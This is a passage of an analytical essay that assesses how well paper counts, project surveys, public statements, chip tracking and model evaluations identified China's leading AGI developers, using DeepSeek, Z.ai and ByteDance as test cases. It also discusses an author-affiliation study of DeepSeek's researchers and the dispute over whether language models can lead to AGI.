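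Papers contributed little to the big companies' inclusion on the list. The case for Alibaba rests mainly on a trillion-parameter model, which its research academy announced in June 2021 with the goal of making it the world's leading AGI model. A national laboratory led by Baidu said in 2017 that it would build a research platform for general AI. A Tencent vice president called AGI the company's "ultimate goal", and the developers of its game-playing program described the software as a "seed" of general AI. For Huawei, the evidence includes a large language model, the planned platform in Wuhan and a newspaper report about an investment plan that assumed general AI by 2030. Hannas and colleagues mention a few papers by Tencent and Huawei staff, but only as supporting detail.

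Declarations of intent also added some less obvious candidates. Horizon Robotics, which makes vehicle chips, had opened a "General AI Lab" in Silicon Valley and said in a job advertisement that its mission was to build AGI. Bohai University, in the northeastern province of Liaoning, was included because of one professor, Liu Kai, the conference organizer who had earlier taught in Wuhan. An endnote lists several small firms with similar ambitions, including one in Hangzhou that planned a "first-generation AGI prototype". Neither Horizon nor Bohai has become a leading developer of general-purpose models.

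### Nine model developers

The next table compares the list and the ranking with nine of the main Chinese companies that develop general-purpose models.

| Company | Founded | On the 2022 list? | In the 2023 top 12? | Has it stated an aim of AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1987 | Yes | No | Reportedly, by 2030 |
| Tencent | 1998 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | 1999 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Baidu | 2000 | Yes | No | A platform for general AI |
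| ByteDance | 2012 | No | No | Yes, but after the list appeared |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 2019 | No, but its founder is mentioned | No | Yes |
| MiniMax | 2021 | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Too new | Too new | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Too new | Too new | Yes |

The 2022 list includes four of the nine organizations. DeepSeek and Moonshot didn't exist when it came out that July, and MiniMax was only a few months old. Four of the remaining six is a respectable result, but a list of China's largest technology companies at the time would have included the same four and ByteDance.

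The indicators missed ByteDance, which owns TikTok, most clearly. They came closer to identifying Z.ai. The 2022 study doesn't mention the company, but its entry for BAAI names Tang Jie as a strong supporter of AGI with a leading role there. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) identifies Tang as a computer science professor at Tsinghua, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the designer of several Chinese language models. A watchboard is meant to follow such leads, and an analyst who had looked into Tang in 2022 would have found the company.

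None of the nine companies is in the 2023 ranking, although most were publishing research at the time. CSET did find papers from some of them. It checked for 20 listed organizations, presumably those in the first two groups, which add up to 20 and include the three it failed to find. If so, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent each had at least one paper. None can have had more than 35, the twelfth-place total.

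The ranking does include Tsinghua, where Z.ai began, in third place. But Tsinghua is connected to a large part of Chinese AI, so no one could have identified Z.ai as a company to watch from the university's high rank.

### Few papers, many authors

DeepSeek shows why companies score so low in these counts. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied the researchers who wrote five papers in which the company described its main models.

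| Paper | Date | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 156 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 197 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 200 |

Under full counting, these papers would give DeepSeek five credits, compared with 35 for the institution ranked twelfth in 2023. Fractional counting could give it no more than five. DeepSeek had also posted other papers, such as DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-VL, so Zegart and Johnston are wrong to describe these five as all of the company's open research. With the other papers included, DeepSeek's count would still look small next to a university's.

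The five papers have an average of 136 authors each, while CSET says that papers in its 2023 collection typically had three to five. At four authors per paper, DeepSeek's 678 author credits would fill about 170 papers, more than Peking University had in the whole collection. This comparison overstates DeepSeek's output, because its lists include people who labeled data or worked on legal compliance, but it shows roughly how much the result depends on publishing habits. A university laboratory with 200 people would normally split its work into dozens of papers, since students need papers to graduate and professors need them for promotion, while a company has less reason to do so.

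A keyword search would have had trouble finding these papers. None of the five abstracts contains "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" or "general AI". Two contain "parameter", which is uninformative and is the only entry from the 2022 keyword list that appears in any of the five.

A company can also release its results without publishing much. DeepSeek made R1 available for anyone to download, along with a related model and six smaller ones. Outsiders could test the models to learn what they could do, so a long series of articles was unnecessary. Other companies offer a model as an online service and publish only a short technical report or an announcement. A publication database may have one record or none for these major results.

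Reading DeepSeek's papers would have been much more useful than counting them. In January 2024 the company reported that its first large model outperformed GPT-3.5 in open-ended tests. By June it reported results comparable to GPT-4 Turbo on programming tasks. Investors took notice only in January 2025, when the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in one day after DeepSeek released its R1 model. An analyst who took the first paper seriously would have had a year's warning.

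### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

Author lists this long are almost staff lists, so they can reveal a good deal about a company. The V3 paper, for example, credits 148 people only with research and engineering, 30 with labeling data and 17 with business and compliance. Two others worked across these groups.

Zegart and Johnston wanted to know where the researchers had trained. They collected the 223 names on the five papers and looked them up in OpenAlex, which lists the institutions on each person's earlier papers. They found profiles for 211 people and affiliations for 201.

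| Affiliations in OpenAlex | Authors | Share of the 201 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one in China, at any time | 197 | 98% |
| Only in China | 111 | 55% |
| At least one in the United States, at any time | 49 | 24% |
| Most recent one in China | 171 | 85% |
| Most recent one in the United States | 15 | 7% |

Stanford HAI, which worked on the project with the Hoover Institution, gives the first figure as 89 percent in a policy brief. The full study names the only four authors without a Chinese affiliation, so its data support 98 percent instead.

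Of the 49 people with an American affiliation, 31 had one for just a year. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train leading AI researchers largely by itself, and that the United States keeps few of those who go there.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models, bringing the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5 percent, had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Affiliations were missing for 24 percent of the authors, up from 10 percent in the first study, where these people had published very little and were probably near the start of their careers. If that is still true, many of the authors without known affiliations may have trained only in China, and the real share could be higher.

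A bigger problem is that OpenAlex seems to have mixed up people whose names look the same in pinyin. Zegart and Johnston place Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States. But Liang studied at Zhejiang University and then ran a hedge fund in China. About a dozen of the 65 American institutions on their list are hospitals, drug companies or other medical organizations, including Pfizer and Boston Children's Hospital. Most of these probably come from namesakes, though a few AI researchers may have begun in medicine.

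Such mistakes would usually add affiliations, so they probably make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are. The finding that most of them trained in China should therefore still hold. The study's claim that they were more experienced than the press had suggested is less certain, because merging several people into one profile also combines their papers and citations. Zegart and Johnston also base part of that claim on an uneven comparison between the 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers and all 265 authors listed on an OpenAI report. The 31 had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for the OpenAI authors, but the median for all DeepSeek authors was only 249.

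Peking University had 20 of the authors, the Chinese Academy of Sciences 18 and Tsinghua 16, followed by Sun Yat-sen and Nanjing universities with ten each. Counting the academy's many institutes raises its figure to 53. Peking University, the academy's CASIA and Tsinghua also took the first three places in CSET's 2023 ranking. Some of this agreement may come from wrong name matches, which are most likely to involve institutions with very large numbers of researchers. But the founders of the newer companies fit the same pattern. Tang Jie teaches at Tsinghua, Moonshot's Yang Zhilin studied there, and MiniMax's Yan Junjie has a doctorate from CASIA. Liang studied at Zhejiang University, which was in the 2023 top five along with Tsinghua and CASIA.

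A university that publishes many papers on advanced AI has many people who know how to do this research, and it is training more of them. CSET's *Fueling China's Innovation* makes a similar point about the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which publishes more science and engineering papers than any other institution and also has an important role in training researchers. The 2023 ranking is therefore quite a good guide to where Chinese companies could find staff, but it doesn't show which companies would hire them or what they would work on.

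### Searching for projects

Analysts can also look for AGI projects directly. Baum did this for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2017, and Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the exercise in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They tried to find every active project in the world and recorded seven things about each, including its size, goals, military connections and attention to safety.

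The second survey started from the 2017 survey and used recent papers from the main AGI journal and conference, searches of Google, Google Scholar, the company database Crunchbase and the software site GitHub, and suggestions from readers. It found 72 active projects, compared with 45 in 2017. Most of the increase came from better searching, because it identified 70 projects that had been active in 2017. The first survey therefore found at most 64 percent of those projects, and probably less, since the second survey must have missed some as well.

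Five of the 72 projects were in China, and another six operated in both China and the United States. The survey's overview includes Baidu Research, Tencent AI Lab, Zeng Yi's research center at CASIA and China's national brain project, which is separate from the artificial brain at Xiamen. It doesn't include Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, Zhipu or BAAI. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched mainly in English and describe their total as a lower bound.

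This method is better than a paper count at finding companies, since a project needs only a website and some sign of real work to be included. Tencent and Baidu were in the 2020 survey, two years before CSET's list. The method is worse at finding university groups that do relevant research without calling it an AGI project. It can also miss government involvement. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government projects and took this as a sign that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI, but BIGAI opened with state backing that same year.

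### Statements, chips and tests

A public statement is the most direct evidence of intent, and it can come before a company has published anything. But a company can say it is pursuing AGI without doing any work on it. Fitzgerald and colleagues found many projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it, so they listed these separately. A search for statements also misses organizations that use other terms, as MiniMax does in some of its announcements. Papers are a useful check on statements. If a company has talked about AGI for five years and its staff have published only on face recognition, its statements are probably weak evidence that it is working on AGI.

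Computing power is harder to fake. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that started DeepSeek, had built a cluster of about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips by 2021, when it had hardly any public profile in AI research. Few Chinese organizations outside the largest technology companies had anything comparable. An analyst who tracked chip purchases might have noticed High-Flyer two years before DeepSeek existed, but could reasonably have assumed that a hedge fund wanted the chips for trading, which was partly true. An organization's papers can help to show what it is doing with its chips. Counting chips is also of little use for identifying approaches that need less computing, such as BIGAI's.

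Even detailed figures on computing can mislead. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $5.6 million, close to the $6 million in the headlines. The company said this covered only the final training run. According to Zegart and Johnston, outside experts put the true computing cost closer to half a billion dollars. An analyst who took the lower number as the cost of a competitive AI program would look for an organization that is far too small.

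Evaluations of finished models are the best evidence of what a developer has achieved, and the only one of these methods that measures progress directly. Hannas and colleagues said in 2022 that nobody knew how to do that. An independent tester can run a Chinese model and an American one on the same problems and compare the scores without knowing how many people worked on either. But this works only once there is a model to test. Testers could have found DeepSeek this way in late 2023 at the earliest, and they can't find a program that keeps its models private. Evaluations are also of little use for research that hasn't yet produced a general-purpose system. Papers can reveal such research years earlier, even if it never leads to a product.

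### The dispute over the route to AGI

This check assumes that the companies with the best models are the right ones to look for. Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in text, and some researchers doubt that this can lead to AGI. If they are right, an analyst should worry less about missing DeepSeek than about missing a new organization that, like BIGAI, is pursuing a different approach.

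Hannas and colleagues argued along these lines in January 2025, though as a warning to American policymakers, not as a defense of their earlier lists. They pointed out that language models produce confident-sounding falsehoods, reason unreliably and use a great deal of energy, yet Western companies had put nearly all their money into them. China was also investing in language models, but it supported brain-inspired and embodied AI as well, so it would have something to fall back on if language models reached a limit.

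They quote several leading Chinese scientists who share these doubts. Zhu Songchun of BIGAI compares China's achievements in language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Zeng Yi believes truly beneficial AI has to mirror the structure of the human brain.

Others on their list of critics are less hostile. Tang Jie thought making models larger still had "a long way to go" but wouldn't guarantee AGI without some contact with the physical world. Huang Tiejun, the founder of BAAI, wanted to combine language models with brain-inspired and embodied AI. Xu Bo, whose institute helped develop the Zidong Taichu model, thought interacting with an environment would help language models become more general. All three have built or overseen large models themselves, and they seem to want to add to the approach rather than abandon it.

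Hannas and colleagues also looked for support in papers published since 2021 that mentioned both general AI and language models. They found 35 in CSET's merged corpus and 43 on the web. They rejected 15 as off topic, and an expert picked 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of Chinese work on the models' shortcomings. But the 24 include papers on more efficient ways to fine-tune a large model and on how models learn from examples in a prompt. Researchers who were confident in language models would publish the same kind of work, because fixing a technology's faults is a normal part of developing it.

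Government plans are also less one-sided than one would expect from the argument. In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued a policy on general AI. One of the five items in the relevant section called for "exploring new paths", including brain-inspired and embodied intelligence, and the other four were about large models.

Model performance since then has weakened the case considerably. In the same month that Hannas and colleagues published their critique, DeepSeek released R1, a model it had trained to reason by rewarding good results. R1 performed about as well on reasoning tasks as OpenAI's o1, one of the best models available at the time. AI systems have since solved important open problems in mathematics and computer science, including some that human specialists had failed to solve. It is no longer plausible that systems built on language models can't do serious reasoning. No brain-inspired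 system has come close to these results.

A narrower version of the objection may still hold. R1 and its successors depend on reinforcement learning as well as on scaling up a text predictor, and current systems also use outside tools such as programs and search engines. Hannas and colleagues allowed that language models might be one part of a general AI. Zhu could say that solving hard math problems still isn't the same as growing up in a world of objects and people. That may be true under Zhu's definition of AGI, and a list of model developers can't settle it.

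But in 2022 Hannas and colleagues used a broader definition that didn't require a humanlike mind, and gave GPT-3 as an example of the move from narrow AI to general AI. By that standard, companies that build language models belonged on the list, and it should have included ByteDance.

The dispute still affects how papers should be used. Zhu's institute, CASIA and the university brain laboratories publish regularly, and most have no widely used model that outsiders could test. If one of their approaches begins to work, the first public sign may well be a paper. A search limited to the companies with the best models would miss it.
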